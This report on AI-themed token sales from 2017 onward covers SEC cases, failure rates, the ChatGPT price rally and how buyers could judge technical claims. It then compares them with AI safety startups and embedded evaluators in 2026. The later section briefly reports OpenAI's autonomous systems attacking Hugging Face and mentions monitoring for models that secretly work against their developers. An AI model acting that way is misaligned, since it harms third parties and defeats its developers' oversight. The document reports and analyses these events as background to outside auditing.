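Snips, a Paris startup, made a voice assistant that ran on the device instead of sending recordings to a company's servers. In 2018 it announced a token sale alongside plans for its own home assistant, but it gave up on the tokens. The speaker maker Sonos bought Snips in November 2019 for about $37 million and released its own voice control, built by the former Snips team, in 2022. The money went to the owners of Snips. If Snips had sold utility tokens, the buyers would have had no automatic claim to it, and Sonos would have had little reason to keep the tokens in use.

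Computable Labs wanted groups of people to build datasets together and vote on what to include, much as in a token-curated registry. Somy and colleagues criticized the design because buyers would see the data and could pass it on. Bharath Ramsundar, one of Computable's founders, later started Deep Forest Sciences, which develops AI for drug discovery. The fate of Computable's own data market is less clear.

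### Two SEC cases

Enigma, a company based in San Francisco and Israel, was developing a way to run programs on data that stays hidden from the computers running them. It also planned a data marketplace. In 2017, it sold 75 million ENG tokens to almost 6,000 people, according to a summary by the law firm Goodwin. The sale raised about $45 million, or 60 cents per token.

In February 2020, the SEC (2020) found that ENG tokens were securities and that Enigma should have registered the sale. In its announcement, the SEC did not accuse Enigma of lying about its technology. Without admitting or denying the findings, Enigma agreed to pay a $500,000 penalty, register the tokens, file regular reports, and set up a process for buyers to claim refunds.

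Enigma filed the registration that September, when it was already replacing the ENG token. The Block's *Enigma files registration statement for its ENG token months after SEC settlement* (2020) reports that the filing described a new blockchain, Secret Network, as "the successor of the Enigma Protocol". Secret had its own token, SCRT, and holders could swap ENG for it one for one. The Australian exchange Cointree did this automatically for its customers, but people who held their tokens themselves had to swap them before a deadline. In *Missed the ENG to SECRET swap*, a thread on Secret's forum, someone who had bought ENG in 2017 asked whether the remaining holders were stuck with worthless tokens, and another user confirmed that they were.

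For those who swapped, the result depended on when they sold. SCRT peaked at $10.64 in October 2021, according to CoinMarketCap's *Secret price*. Someone who had paid $600 for 1,000 ENG could have sold then for $10,640. Around the start of December 2026, the same 1,000 tokens were worth $2.98.

SCRT had already lost 99% of its peak value by about May 2026, when CryptoSlate's *Secret* listed it at 9.9 cents, with a total supply of 355 million tokens. By December the supply had grown to 1.46 billion and the price had fallen by a further 97%. If the total value had stayed the same, the larger supply would have lowered the price by only about 75%. The listings do not show where the extra tokens came from.

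Boon.Tech's case involved fraud. The Virginia company raised about $5 million from some 1,500 people between November 2017 and January 2018. In its white paper, the company said it aimed to become "the world's first Artificial Intelligence powered job marketplace", where employers would hire freelancers and pay them in cryptocurrency. According to the SEC's order in *In the Matter of Kelvin Boon, LLC and Rajesh Pavithran* (2020), the company made two important false claims.

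First, Boon.Tech said it had "patent pending technology" that protected users from swings in cryptocurrency prices. No such technology existed. The founder, Rajesh Pavithran, was converting users' deposits into other digital assets through his personal accounts and converting them back when a job was done, so users could lose money if those assets fell in value. Second, the company said it was faster than its competitors because it had built its own blockchain, but it was developing its platform on Ethereum, as they were.

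None of the SEC's fraud findings concern the AI, so they don't establish whether it existed or worked. The white paper said what Boon.Tech "aims to become", and it is harder to prove that an aim is false than that a patent application does not exist.

Pavithran asked at least 20 exchanges to list Boon Coin. At least four listed it, but several had dropped it by mid-2019 because there was so little trading. Boon.Tech was closing down by the time of the order in August 2020. The SEC (2020) announced that the company, without admitting or denying the findings, had agreed to give up the $5 million plus about $600,000 in interest, and that Pavithran had accepted a $150,000 penalty and a ban on running public companies. The order directed the money to the US Treasury, not to the buyers. According to the order, the company had less than $5 million in assets, so it may not have been able to pay in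 full.

These two cases show that a legal violation did not always mean a failed product. According to the SEC, Enigma broke the registration rules, yet it led to a working blockchain. The cases do not show how common fraud was among AI token sellers, because the SEC could pursue only a small share of the sales and had no authority over many foreign ones.

### The odds for token sales in general

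Most token sales of the period turned out badly for people who kept their tokens. The accounting firm EY followed 141 of the largest sales of 2017, which had raised 87% of that year's token-sale money. By the second half of 2018, 86% of the leading tokens were trading below their first exchange price, and 30% had lost nearly all their value. Ten tokens accounted for 99% of the gains, and most of them were from projects that built blockchains or related infrastructure, not consumer services.

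Only 25 projects had a prototype or a working product. EY gives this as 29%, which means it could assess only about 86 of the 141. Seven of the 25 accepted ordinary money as well as their own token, which helped customers but also meant that customers didn't need to buy the token. At least one company had stopped accepting its token.

EY studied large sales, and small ones often failed sooner. *Nearly Half of 2017's Cryptocurrency 'ICO' Projects Have Already Died* (Morris, 2018) describes a survey by the news site Bitcoin.com of 902 sales from 2017. By February 2018, 418 of them (46%) had failed, 142 before raising any money and 276 afterward. Bitcoin.com classed another 113 as "semi-failed" because the team had gone quiet or the community had faded away.

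The headline figure exaggerates how much money buyers lost. Of the 760 projects that got past fundraising, 36% failed, not counting the semi-failed ones. All the failed projects together had raised $233 million, only a few percent of the 2017 total. Projects with tens of millions of dollars, such as SingularityNET and Neuromation, could pay their staff for years even if they had few customers, so their survival into the 2020s is weaker evidence of demand than it would be for a company that depended on sales.

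The economists Hugo Benedetti and Leonard Kostovetsky checked token projects' Twitter activity and found that only about 44% were still active four months after their sales ended. They also found that buyers who sold on the first day of trading gained 82% on average, after adjusting for the rise in the wider market, even if every token that failed to reach an exchange counted as a total loss. This is consistent with EY's figures, because a few very large gains raise an average and EY measured what happened after trading began.

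These studies cover all kinds of projects. The records of AI ventures are too incomplete to show whether those ventures did better or worse than the rest.

### The rally after ChatGPT

AI tokens had a second boom after OpenAI released ChatGPT on 30 November 2022. Ante and Demir (2024) measured it in *The ChatGPT effect on AI-themed cryptocurrencies* using an event study, a standard method for estimating how news affects a price. They followed ten tokens, including those of SingularityNET, Fetch.ai, Numerai and DeepBrain Chain.

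For each token, they first used 100 days of earlier prices to estimate how it usually moved when Bitcoin did. They then calculated the part of each day's return that this pattern could not explain:

Abnormal return = token's return − (a + b × Bitcoin's return)

Here *a* is the token's usual daily drift and *b* is its sensitivity to Bitcoin. If *a* is zero, *b* is 0.5, Bitcoin rises 4% and the token rises 10%, the abnormal return is 8%.

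| Period after the release | Average abnormal return |
|---|---|
| Launch day | 2.7% |
| First week | 18.3% |
| First two weeks | 41.7% |

Nine of the ten tokens had gained by the end of the two weeks. More than half of the total gain came on 9 December, when worldwide searches for ChatGPT were near a temporary peak.

Ante and Demir estimated *b* at only about 0.04, which means the AI tokens hardly moved with Bitcoin. They call this surprising, because most cryptocurrencies do move with Bitcoin. One possible explanation is that the dates of the two price series don't match. The low estimate probably matters little here, because Bitcoin rose only about 1% in those two weeks, according to CoinGecko, so almost any adjustment for it would be small.

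The size of the effect is still uncertain. *The Influence of ChatGPT on Artificial Intelligence Related Crypto Assets*, by Saggu and Ante, compared AI tokens with a mix of other crypto assets chosen to resemble them before ChatGPT's release. It estimated a gain of 10.7% to 15.6% over one month and 35.5% to 41.3% over two. The one-month estimate is well below the other study's two-week figure, though both studies found that prices rose. Saggu and Ante connect the rise with Google searches about AI.

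Token prices jumped within days of ChatGPT's launch, though the projects' own products had not changed. Buyers may have expected ChatGPT to increase demand for every kind of AI service, including decentralized ones. That was a reasonable bet, but it does not explain why prices rose so quickly. Ballis and Anastasiou (2023), in *Testing for Herding in Artificial Intelligence–Themed Cryptocurrencies Following the Launch of ChatGPT*, found that investors in AI tokens tended to copy one another when prices were falling, regardless of their own beliefs. The finding does not cover the rally, but it suggests that many traders were watching each other more closely than the products.

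Small trades could also move some of these prices. CoinGecko listed 15 AI tokens at the time, and Ante and Demir left out five because each had less than $20,000 in daily trading volume.

### What the tokens are worth now

The rally lasted, with interruptions, until the spring of 2024, when FET traded above $3. Most of that gain has since disappeared. The table compares original sale prices with prices from 2026. AGI and ENG no longer trade under those names, so their rows show the value of the tokens that holders could swap them for.

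| Token sold | Sale price | Price in 2026 | Change |
|---|---|---|---|
| FET (Fetch.ai) | $0.087 | $0.096, second half of the year | +11% |
| AGI (SingularityNET), now 0.433 FET | $0.072 | $0.042, second half of the year | −42% |
| ENG (Enigma), now 1 SCRT | $0.60 | $0.0030, December | −99.5% |
| CTXC (Cortex), private sale | $0.53 | $0.0009, June | −99.8% |
| NTK (Neuromation) | $0.83 | $0.00035, November | −99.96% |

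Buyers in Fetch.AI's public sale who held their tokens for more than seven years earned a return below US inflation. They still did far better than Neuromation's buyers, who were left with about 42 cents for every $1,000 they had spent on NTK. According to CoinMarketCap, NTK never traded above its average sale price. The FET price comes from CoinDesk's *Artificial Superintelligence Alliance*, an undated listing that appears to be from after July.

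NTK also shows that a token can survive with very little activity. In November 2026, CoinMarketCap counted 15,850 holders but recorded no trading in the previous 24 hours. The NTK in circulation was worth about $27,000 on paper, but CoinMarketCap put its liquidity, roughly the money available for trades, at 0.1% of that, or $27. Most holders had probably forgotten their tokens or did not think them worth the cost of selling.

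A token that people trade may still have few users. On the day of CoinDesk's listing, traders exchanged $41.5 million of FET, about 19% of its total market value. Someone who sells FET on an exchange and buys it back an hour later adds to that figure without using Fetch.ai's agents. Secret's figures allow a more direct comparison between a token's value and its use. At one point in 2026, CoinGecko valued all SCRT in circulation at $5.4 million, while people had deposited only about $42,000 in the network's financial applications. Deposits do not measure all use, since some applications do not require them, but $42,000 is very little for a network with hundreds of millions of tokens in circulation.

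Looking only at token prices can also overlook work that survived. Judging Neuromation by NTK's price would miss the business that Goltsev and his partners now run, and OpenMined's software has no token price. Mafrur (2025), in *AI-Based Crypto Tokens*, found that many AI token projects resemble ordinary AI services with token payments and votes added. Such a service can do well without its token.

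## Could buyers have judged the technical claims at the time?

Buyers of SingularityNET's tokens in December 2017 could not have known that large language models would weaken the case for a market of narrow AI programs. But they could have seen that the marketplace did not exist yet, and they could have asked why developers needed a new currency to sell their work. A few analysts raised such doubts in 2018. Economists and lawyers have since tested how much buyers could have learned from white papers, code and expert ratings.

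### The skeptics of 2018

The technology analyst Adrian Bowles called SingularityNET's plan impressive but was in no hurry to invest. He was writing in *Blockchain Isn’t Enough to Get Me Excited About AGI-ICOs*, apparently published in the fall of 2018 by the advisory firm Aragon Research. For years companies had told him that their artificial general intelligence was almost ready. Two of them were now marketing token sales, and he noted that "you can buy their tokens but not their product".

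Bowles also warned that if such ventures failed, it might be hard to tell whether the technology or the financing was to blame. This proved true of SingularityNET. Customers may have stayed away because the AI services were poor or because they had to buy tokens first, and public records do not show which.

Bowles's criticism was weaker on AI itself. The two companies claimed that they had worked out general intelligence and only needed to scale it up, which he plainly doubted. He was probably right about them, but firms that had not sold tokens did give language models much of the promised breadth by scaling them up.

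*AI in Blockchain*, a guide for business readers from the market research firm Emerj, seems to date from the same year and covered more projects. Emerj found no business in which the combination of AI and blockchain was critical, and it thought large-scale use was at least five years away. That estimate was, if anything, optimistic, since Allen and colleagues still found no real adoption among mainstream AI developers in 2026.

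Emerj did less well at telling the projects apart. It could not find a demonstration of SingularityNET's app or any measurable results from DeepBrain Chain, but it was just as skeptical of Numerai. It found no performance figures for Numerai's hedge fund, no well-known partners and no senior executives with AI experience. It also misunderstood Numerai's contest, saying that entrants predicted the fund's own performance when they actually predicted stock returns.

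When a young company had no case studies or major customers, Emerj looked at its leaders' backgrounds and its investors. Goertzel chaired an AI research society, and DeepBrain Chain's head of AI had a doctorate and had worked at Samsung. Numerai's founder had a mathematics degree. Buyers who judged by credentials would have ranked Numerai last, although it became the most successful of the three ventures.

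Emerj also treated investment from well-known venture capital firms as a good sign, because these firms examine a company for months before they invest. Numerai met this test, since Union Square Ventures had led a $6 million investment in it in December 2016. Talla also had venture backing, but its Botchain project still failed.

### Did the code match the promises?

A token buyer had one advantage over someone buying shares in a startup. The seller could write its promises into a smart contract, and buyers could read the code before they paid. *Coin-Operated Capitalism* (Cohney, Hoffman and colleagues, 2019) examined how often sellers did this by comparing the white papers and sale agreements from 50 of the largest token sales of 2017 with the code. Those sales had raised about $2.6 billion, and the researchers could audit 45 of the projects.

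| Promise | Projects that made it | Projects whose code enforced it |
|---|---|---|
| A limit on the supply of tokens | 40 | 29 |
| Destroying some tokens, for example unsold ones | 19 | 12 |
| Vesting for founders and other insiders | 36 | 11 |

Twelve of the 50 projects had code that let someone change how the token worked after the sale, and only four of those had told buyers so.

Buyers do not seem to have cared whether a token's code enforced the vesting its sellers promised. Tokens with vesting in their code earned about the same returns as those with only a promise. Of the five most popular English-language rating sites, only one published anything about code quality, with little detail.

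The messaging company Kik sold a token called Kin, whose smart contract released Kik's 30% of the supply on the schedule in the white paper. Cohney and colleagues found no code for the detailed schedule that was supposed to govern another 60%, which belonged to a foundation. The foundation could still have kept to that schedule voluntarily or under an ordinary contract, but buyers had to trust it to do so.

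Enigma, also in the sample, had promised vesting and the destruction of some tokens, but the audit found neither in its code. Yet Enigma's work led to a functioning blockchain, while many sellers whose code matched their promises more closely may have delivered nothing. Token code can show what insiders are able to do with their tokens, but it shows almost nothing about whether the product will work.

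Reading the code also took skill. Polybius, which planned an online bank, had left part of its contract in a form meant for machines, and buyers would have needed an expensive specialist to work out what it did. The study came too late for many buyers. According to CryptoSlate's *World's First Legal Literature on ICOs Calls Out Fundraising Method*, its first version appeared on 17 July 2018, seven months after SingularityNET's sale.

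### Which disclosures went with survival?

In 2019, Howell and colleagues expanded their study of token sales to 1,520 projects, 30% of which had failed by November 2018. They had enough information on 961 of the projects to estimate how failure varied with each feature while holding the others constant.

| Feature | Difference in the failure rate |
|---|---|
| Tokens reserved for future contributors | 8 percentage points lower |
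| Earlier venture capital investment | 8 points lower |
| A published white paper | 7 points lower |
| A budget for the money raised | 6 points lower |
| A founder with a computer science background | 5 points lower |
| Vesting for insiders | 3 points lower |

These hints are useful, but even combined with the sale date they explained only about 15% of the variation in failure. They also do not show that publishing a budget helps a project survive, since serious teams may be more likely to write one.

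Among 451 projects whose tokens traded on exchanges, those with public code failed 11 percentage points less often, and those with a Telegram group failed 20 points less often. Anyone can open a Telegram group in a few minutes, so that difference probably reflects how active the team was rather than the quality of its technology.

The definition of failure was also lenient. A project counted as failed only if it had no active website, no listing on CoinMarketCap and no other sign of activity online. Neuromation's token, which hardly anyone trades, would still not have counted as a failure in November 2026.

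The evidence on investors is less clear. An August 2018 version of the paper by Howell and colleagues, which used a smaller sample, found no link between venture backing and failure. In *Token-Based Crowdfunding*, Drobetz, Hornuf and colleagues (2024) found that backing by specialist crypto funds could be a bad sign. Among the 3,864 token ventures they followed from 2015 to 2021, those with such backing had a 24% higher risk of closing before they became profitable and a 42% higher risk of closing before they had a full product.

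This result came from hedge funds that traded tokens. It did not appear for funds that behaved like traditional venture capitalists. A fund that buys tokens can attract other buyers by its reputation and sell to them at the higher price, while a firm that buys shares in a startup usually has to wait years for its money. Emerj's advice to look for venture capital was therefore sounder when the investors held shares, as Numerai's did, than when they were funds buying tokens they could soon resell.

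### White papers and expert ratings

White papers mixed facts with salesmanship, and sellers had a reason to exaggerate. In *Entrepreneurial Finance and Moral Hazard*, Momtaz (2019) used language-analysis software to measure exaggeration in the white papers of 495 token sales. Projects that exaggerated raised more money in less time. Their tokens had lower initial returns once trading began, and the projects were more likely to eventually fail.

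Nobody checked white papers before a sale, and few sellers faced a penalty afterward. Each buyer had too little at stake to investigate alone. A team that admitted its AI might not work would probably have raised less than an equally good team that didn't. Momtaz argues that trading corrected some of this, because the token price combined what many people knew, but by then the seller already had the money.

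Buyers could not safely rely on technical detail either. A study summarized on LexBlog found that longer and more technical white papers predicted fundraising success. Thewissen, Shrestha and colleagues sorted the contents of 5,210 white papers into 30 topics and found that the technical features of the sale mattered most to a project's value. Such detail may come from a capable team or from one that has noticed what buyers like, and most readers could not have told the difference.

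Many buyers relied on volunteer experts on rating sites instead of reading the technical claims themselves. Barth, Laturnus and colleagues (2023), in *Conflicted Analysts and Initial Coin Offerings*, collected data on 5,337 token sales from one such site, ICObench, and studied 13,831 ratings by 530 experts. About 36% of all the sales raised any money, compared with 47% of those in the top quarter by rating.

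Some experts also ran their own token sales, and they gave higher ratings to projects whose team members had earlier rated those sales, especially if the earlier rating was generous. Barth and colleagues found that highly rated sales were more likely to flop when more of their ratings were reciprocal in this way. They did not find more fraud among these sales, so the experts may have been favoring friends without knowingly helping swindlers.

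Researchers disagree about whether ratings predicted a token's performance after the sale. *The Wisdom of Crowds in FinTech*, a study of nearly 3,400 sales, found that they did over the long run. *Experts or Charlatans?* (Florysiak and Schandlbauer, 2022) found that buyers had relied on ratings and neglected informative white papers, even though the white paper's content mattered once a token was trading and the ratings did not. Poor data may explain part of the conflict. *ICO Success and Post-ICO Performance* (Lyandres, Palazzo and Rabetti, 2020) combined 19 data sources, checked their quality and overturned some earlier findings.

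### Do these results apply to AI projects?

None of these studies looked at AI projects separately. Howell and colleagues sorted their sample into 12 industries, none of which was AI. The 50 sales in *Coin-Operated Capitalism* do not include SingularityNET, Ocean, Botchain, Cortex or Numerai.

The findings on vesting, exaggeration and ratings probably apply to AI projects too, because they sold the same kind of token to much the same buyers. The findings about industries are a weaker guide. In Howell and colleagues' data, projects that planned a new blockchain failed 18 percentage points less often than marketplaces for goods and services outside cryptocurrency. A buyer relying on that difference would have preferred Cortex to SingularityNET, but Cortex's token has lost far more of its value.

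AI claims were also harder to check than claims about tokens. A token contract is public and does the same thing every time, but an AI model usually sits on the seller's server, where outsiders can see only the examples the seller chooses. Sophia, the robot that promoted SingularityNET's token sale, could impress an audience, but watching it told buyers nothing about the marketplace, which had not opened. Buyers therefore needed to assess these ventures with questions they could answer without judging the AI.

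### Five questions for a buyer

A careful reader could have asked the following questions about any of these ventures and looked for answers in its white paper, its code and interviews with its founders.

1. Is there a working system? A demonstration is a start, though a modest one. Drobetz and colleagues found that more than 60% of startup failures came between the pilot and the full product. Even so, 11 of the 50 large projects in *Coin-Operated Capitalism* had not released so much as a demonstration by January 2019.
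2. Is there a paying user? This means someone outside the project who spends their own money because they want the service. Partners, registrations and people who earn tokens for taking part do not count. A company that uses the work in its own business is a borderline case.
3. What does the blockchain add over a database? The reader can imagine one company keeping all the records and ask what would go wrong. If the answer is only that the project could not sell tokens, the blockchain is there for the fundraising.
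4. Who checks the result? The best answer is a measure that neither the seller nor the workers can influence. A vote by token holders is much weaker, and so is the seller's word.
5. Can insiders sell before delivery? The white paper should say when founders may sell, and the contract should enforce it. Most vesting schedules follow the calendar, so insiders may be free to sell while the product is still unfinished. A few projects, such as the computing marketplace Golem, tied the release of tokens to development milestones.

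The table applies these questions to five ventures. Some dates come from later records, but all the events took place before 2020. "Not assessed" means only that the table's evidence does not settle the question, and the venture may well have published an answer.

| Venture | Working system? | Paying user? | What did the blockchain add? | Who checked the result? | Could insiders sell first? |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
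| SingularityNET | Not at the December 2017 sale; beta in February 2019 | None before the beta; no audited figures after it | Payments between strangers without a central operator | The customer | Founders' tokens vested gradually |
| Ocean | Not at the first sale in January 2018; beta in April 2019 | None before the beta; no audited figures after it | Token rewards for sharing data | No outside measure of data quality | Not assessed |
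| Botchain | One application from May 2018, without the planned identity and audit services | None of its 19 partners had rolled it out in 2018 | Little that a secure central log could not do | Curators checked who owned a bot, not how it behaved | Not assessed |
| Cortex | Not at the February 2018 private sale; main network in June 2019 | None before the main network; not assessed after it | Agreement among many computers on a model's output | Every full node, but only that the calculation was right | Not assessed |
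| Numerai | Yes, before its token existed | Its own hedge fund | Public proof that it destroyed lost stakes | Later stock prices | Not assessed |

Botchain's technical claims were the easiest to judge, because Rob May answered several of the relevant questions himself. Two of his interviews contained most of the information a buyer needed.

SingularityNET, Ocean and Cortex all sold tokens based on plans, and each took more than a year to release a product. This does not make the sales dishonest, since venture capital firms also pay for plans, though they get better terms.

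### Would the questions have picked the right ventures?

A buyer who insisted on a good answer to all five would probably have rejected Numerai. Its blockchain was useful for showing publicly that Numerai destroyed the tokens contestants lost as deposits. If a company keeps those deposits, contestants may suspect it of marking them down to make money. But contestants still had to trust Numerai to calculate their scores, so the blockchain was convenient but hardly necessary. Also, the paying user was Numerai's own fund, whose results Emerj could not find.

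A buyer who cared most about the customer and the outside measure would have accepted Numerai and rejected the other four. But it is easy to choose a rule that looks good once the outcomes are known, and this one would also have approved Quantopian, which ran a similar business without a token and closed in 2020.

A project could do well on several of the questions and still disappoint, as Cortex did. By the end of 2019 it had a working network, a use for the blockchain that a database could not have served, and a strict check on each calculation, but there is little sign that many people wanted to pay for this.

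Asking these questions could also have led a buyer to miss large gains. Ethereum sold ether for about 31 cents in 2014, about a year before its network opened, when it had no working public system or paying users. A cautious buyer would have declined, even though Ethereum had a strong answer on what its blockchain added. Ether traded at around $800 when SingularityNET's sale began.

Only 19% of the ventures that Drobetz and colleagues followed reached operating success, so a buyer who dismissed every token sale without asking any questions would have been right about four times in five. Bowles and Emerj deserve some credit for their doubts, but they would deserve more if they had also picked out a venture that went on to do well.

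Few projects had launched a product by 2018, so nobody could yet say how often one succeeded. That September, The Next Web's *Research* (2018) reported an estimate that 46% of token sales raised nothing and 40% raised more than $1 million, but those figures measured only fundraising.

Many buyers also had no strong reason to investigate. Those who sold on the first day of trading made large gains on average, whether or not the product would ever work. Their profits depended on short-term demand for the token, which a popular white paper with exaggerated claims could arguably increase.

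A fairer test of the five questions is still possible. The lists of AI projects from early 2020 include 14 whose later history has not been traced. Someone who does not know what became of them could score each one from its archived white paper and code before looking up the outcome. Fourteen projects would be too few to settle much, but the scorer could not have chosen the questions to fit the results.

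## Which lessons apply to AI safety startups?

AI safety startups sell products or services that are supposed to make AI systems safer. Like the token buyers of 2017, their customers pay for technical work that few of them can check. But the startups raise money differently from the token sellers, and some publish their methods.

### The market in 2026

Startups that protect companies' own AI systems have attracted the most buyers. Lakera, from Zurich, makes a filter that reads the text going into and out of a customer's AI system and tries to block attacks. The security company Check Point agreed to buy Lakera in September 2025. Cisco bought a similar business, Robust Intelligence, in 2024, and F5 bought another, CalypsoAI, for $180 million.

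Other startups study the AI models themselves. Irregular, which tests how well models can carry out cyberattacks, raised $80 million in 2025. Goodfire sells interpretability (working out what happens inside a model as it produces an answer) and raised $50 million in April 2025, partly from Anthropic. *OpenAI Somewhat Embeds Good Evaluators* (Mowshowitz, 2026) relays a report in The Information that OpenAI considered buying Goodfire for over $5 billion and that Goodfire turned it down.

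Nonprofits do much of the same work with donated money. METR, which tests what advanced models can do and how well their developers control them, received about $17 million in 2024 through the Audacious Project, a philanthropic fund. Transluce, a nonprofit research lab, investigates how models behave. Apollo Research looks for models that secretly work against their developers' intentions and offers a monitoring tool called Watcher.

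A few companies combine testing with insurance. The Artificial Intelligence Underwriting Company, which raised $15 million in 2025, checks AI agents against its own safety standard and arranges cover for the damage they cause. An insurer that misjudges an agent has to pay claims, so it has a stronger reason to test carefully than a consultant who collects the same fee either way.

Any estimate of the AI safety market's size would depend heavily on how "AI safety" is defined. The term can mean stopping a shop's chatbot from leaking customer data, or stopping a powerful model from escaping its developer's control. The first problem already costs companies money, so it is easier to build a business on.

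### Why AI companies are letting outsiders in

Demand for outside checks grew quickly in the second half of 2026, after OpenAI's autonomous systems attacked the model-sharing site Hugging Face. According to Apollo Research's *Embedded Evaluators are necessary for meaningful external testing* (2026), tests of a finished model could not have caught the problem, which arose much earlier in development. Apollo wants to test models during development itself, but its point is sound, because a model that its developer uses internally can cause harm months before its release.

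Political pressure followed, and on 3 December 2026 SpaceX, Google, Meta, Nvidia, OpenAI and Anthropic agreed with the White House to hire an external auditor by the end of the month. The Jerusalem Post's *Trump's AI task force sets deadline for external auditor* reports that they also committed to minimum standards for their internal controls by 31 January 2027. The pledges are voluntary and set no deadline for the auditors to finish, as Stan (2026) reports in *White House says AI labs will hire auditors to ‘monitor model safety’*. A company could therefore meet the December deadline by signing a contract with an auditor.

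Anthropic and OpenAI had already let some evaluators in.

| Evaluator | Company | What it can do | A limit on what the public learns |
|---|---|---|---|
| METR | Anthropic | Six staff work in the company's offices with employee-like access | Anthropic can require some redactions |
| METR | OpenAI | Look for misbehavior in the company's largest training run of one type | OpenAI can redact confidential information |
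| Apollo Research | OpenAI | Six staff examine training, tests and internal use for four months | Information from staff needs OpenAI's confirmation or independent proof |
| Transluce | OpenAI | Review the company's own alignment tests for six weeks | No results on models that OpenAI uses only internally |
| Goodfire | OpenAI | Analyze the inside of models during training | Its main readers are OpenAI's researchers |

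Anthropic also works with SecureBio, which specializes in biological risks, and the consulting firm Accenture. Anthropic's *An update on independent evaluators* (2026) states that independent evaluators should hold no equity in the company they assess and not depend on it financially or operationally.

OpenAI's chief executive, Sam Altman, had promised "employee-like access" in September. Several researchers told NPR that the program fell far short of that promise (*OpenAI announces new AI safety program; researchers worry it won't be enough*, 2026). Sydney Von Arx, who founded the research group Nightingale, said that only two of the four organizations seemed free to talk to employees and that none could read the company's internal messages. OpenAI replied that there were no standards yet for such work and that it expected to deepen the relationships.

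Wide access does not guarantee that the public sees the evidence. METR's *Independent Assessment of AI R&D Acceleration at Anthropic in October 2026* (2026), published in November, examined how much AI was speeding up Anthropic's research. It states that Anthropic redacted most of the evidence METR had found most informative, to avoid helping other AI developers. METR could still publish its main conclusions about risk and list the important evidence it could not discuss, but readers have to trust METR's account of what that evidence showed.

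### What safety products share with tokens

Economists use the term "credence good" for something whose quality a buyer cannot judge even after using it. Michael Darby and Edi Karni introduced the idea in 1973, using the example of repairs. A driver whose car runs well after a costly repair may never know whether the car needed it. Similarly, a company that buys protection against a rare disaster may never learn whether it worked, whereas a shop that bought photo labels on SingularityNET could at least look at the labels.

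Suppose a serious AI failure hits 2% of companies a year, and a product cuts that to 1%. A seller with 100 customers would expect one failure a year, compared with two if the product did nothing. Chance can easily hide a difference that small. Even if the product were worthless, there would be a 13% chance that all 100 customers got through the year without a failure. With only ten customers the chance would be 82%, so a young company's clean record is very weak evidence that its product works.

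Numerai could score predictions against later stock prices, but AI safety startups have no published count of averted disasters to measure their work against. The worst harms that safety researchers worry about, such as people permanently losing control of AI, also have no past rate to use as a baseline.

When results are this hard to see, buyers can end up judging a product by the seller's mission instead. SingularityNET told buyers that a few companies should not own AI, and a safety startup may tell customers that AI could be catastrophic. Both worries are reasonable, but neither is evidence that a product works. Sincere founders have less reason to deceive their customers, but they can still be wrong about what they have built.

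### What is different

Most safety startups raise money by selling shares, and founders usually have to wait years for an acquisition, a stock market listing or a private sale before they can sell their own. Token founders could sometimes sell their tokens before they had a product. Shareholders also have legal rights and can ask to see the company's records.

Some safety startups also have customers who test products before buying them. Engineers at Dropbox described in 2024 how they had evaluated Lakera's filter and deployed it. Dropbox was paying to solve a problem it already had. METR and Apollo Research publish many of their methods, so other researchers can repeat or criticize the work.

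Selling shares does not prevent false claims, however. In April 2025, federal prosecutors in New York charged Albert Saniger, the founder of the shopping app Nate, with securities fraud and wire fraud. Nate had raised more than $40 million on the promise that its AI could complete purchases on any online store. According to the indictment, its automation rate was "effectively zero", and contractors in a Philippine call center completed the purchases by hand. Prosecutors said Saniger restricted access to the real figures, even inside the company.

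These are allegations, and Nate did not sell AI safety. But its investors were professionals, and they could have checked its claim by asking to watch 50 purchases from inside the company. Most claims about AI safety are far harder to check. Investors who have the right to examine a company may not use that right well, particularly when they fear losing the deal to a rival.

### The argument over profit

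Eric Ho, who now runs Goodfire, argued in 2023 for more for-profit companies working on AI alignment (making AI systems pursue the goals people intend). One of his reasons was that investors can supply far more money than philanthropists. Esben Kran and Finn Metz made the narrower argument in 2024 that a safety startup could do good if its profits depended entirely on making AI safer and it did not compete with the leading AI developers.

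Their first condition is hard to meet. A customer may care more about getting a certificate to show regulators than about finding faults, and the seller then earns its money by being quick and agreeable. Tomek Korbak, a safety researcher whom OpenAI fired, told followers after the November announcement that embedded audits would work only with real employee-level access, "as opposed to being hired to do a specific job". Mowshowitz thought Goodfire's role looked much like contract work for OpenAI, though he was glad OpenAI was getting the help.

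Good experimental evidence on auditors' pay comes from the Indian state of Gujarat, where factories had to commission pollution audits and chose and paid the auditors themselves. Esther Duflo, Michael Greenstone and co-authors worked with the regulator to change this for a random group of factories. The regulator assigned their auditors at random, paid them from a central fund, and had others repeat some of the measurements. These auditors were 80% less likely to falsely report that a factory met the standard, and these factories cut their pollution. The White House's signatories will hire their own auditors, as Gujarat's factories originally did.

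Nonprofit status removes only part of the problem. Transluce's *Announcing an Embedded Assessment Pilot with OpenAI* states that Transluce accepts no payment from OpenAI, but OpenAI approves Transluce's staff and decides on its requests for more access. Transluce also hopes to return for a fuller assessment in 2027. Even an unpaid group in that position has a reason to stay on good terms with the company. Transluce has some protection because it can publish which requests OpenAI refused and send its unredacted findings to a committee of the OpenAI Foundation's board.

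Evaluators have begun to write standards for their own independence. One such standard, AEF-1, has a checklist that covers whether staff work for a company while evaluating it. Bak-Coleman (2026), in *Manufacturing Independence in AI Evaluation Pt. 2*, objects that this misses people who recently left the company or are about to join it. Citing METR's own disclosures, he points out that one evaluator in its assessment of Anthropic was discussing a job there, yet the checklist recorded no simultaneous employment. By comparison, the scientific journal PNAS asks authors about competing interests from the previous four years.

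Another of Bak-Coleman's examples is Goodfire, which took investment from Anthropic in 2025 and became an assessor of Anthropic's main rival in 2026. If Anthropic still holds the stake, AEF-1 would require Goodfire to disclose it but would not rule out the arrangement for that reason alone. There is no public sign that Anthropic controls Goodfire. The safety field is small, so excluding everyone with a past connection to an AI company might leave few qualified evaluators. Disclosing those connections and having other people repeat the tests would probably do more good than a ban.

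### Numbers that did not hold up

Precise figures can mislead as badly as vague promises. Workado, an Arizona company, sold a tool for detecting whether a person or an AI had written a text, and advertised it as 98% accurate. In April 2025 the US Federal Trade Commission, which polices deceptive advertising, announced a case against the company. It said independent testing had found the tool only 53% accurate on general writing; a coin toss would average 50%.

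The FTC alleged that the model behind the tool could effectively classify only academic writing, although Workado had told customers that it also drew on blog posts and Wikipedia entries. A tool can do well on one kind of text and fail on another, so an accuracy figure means little without a description of the test. Workado agreed to an order that bars it from making such claims without reliable evidence, and the order became final that August.

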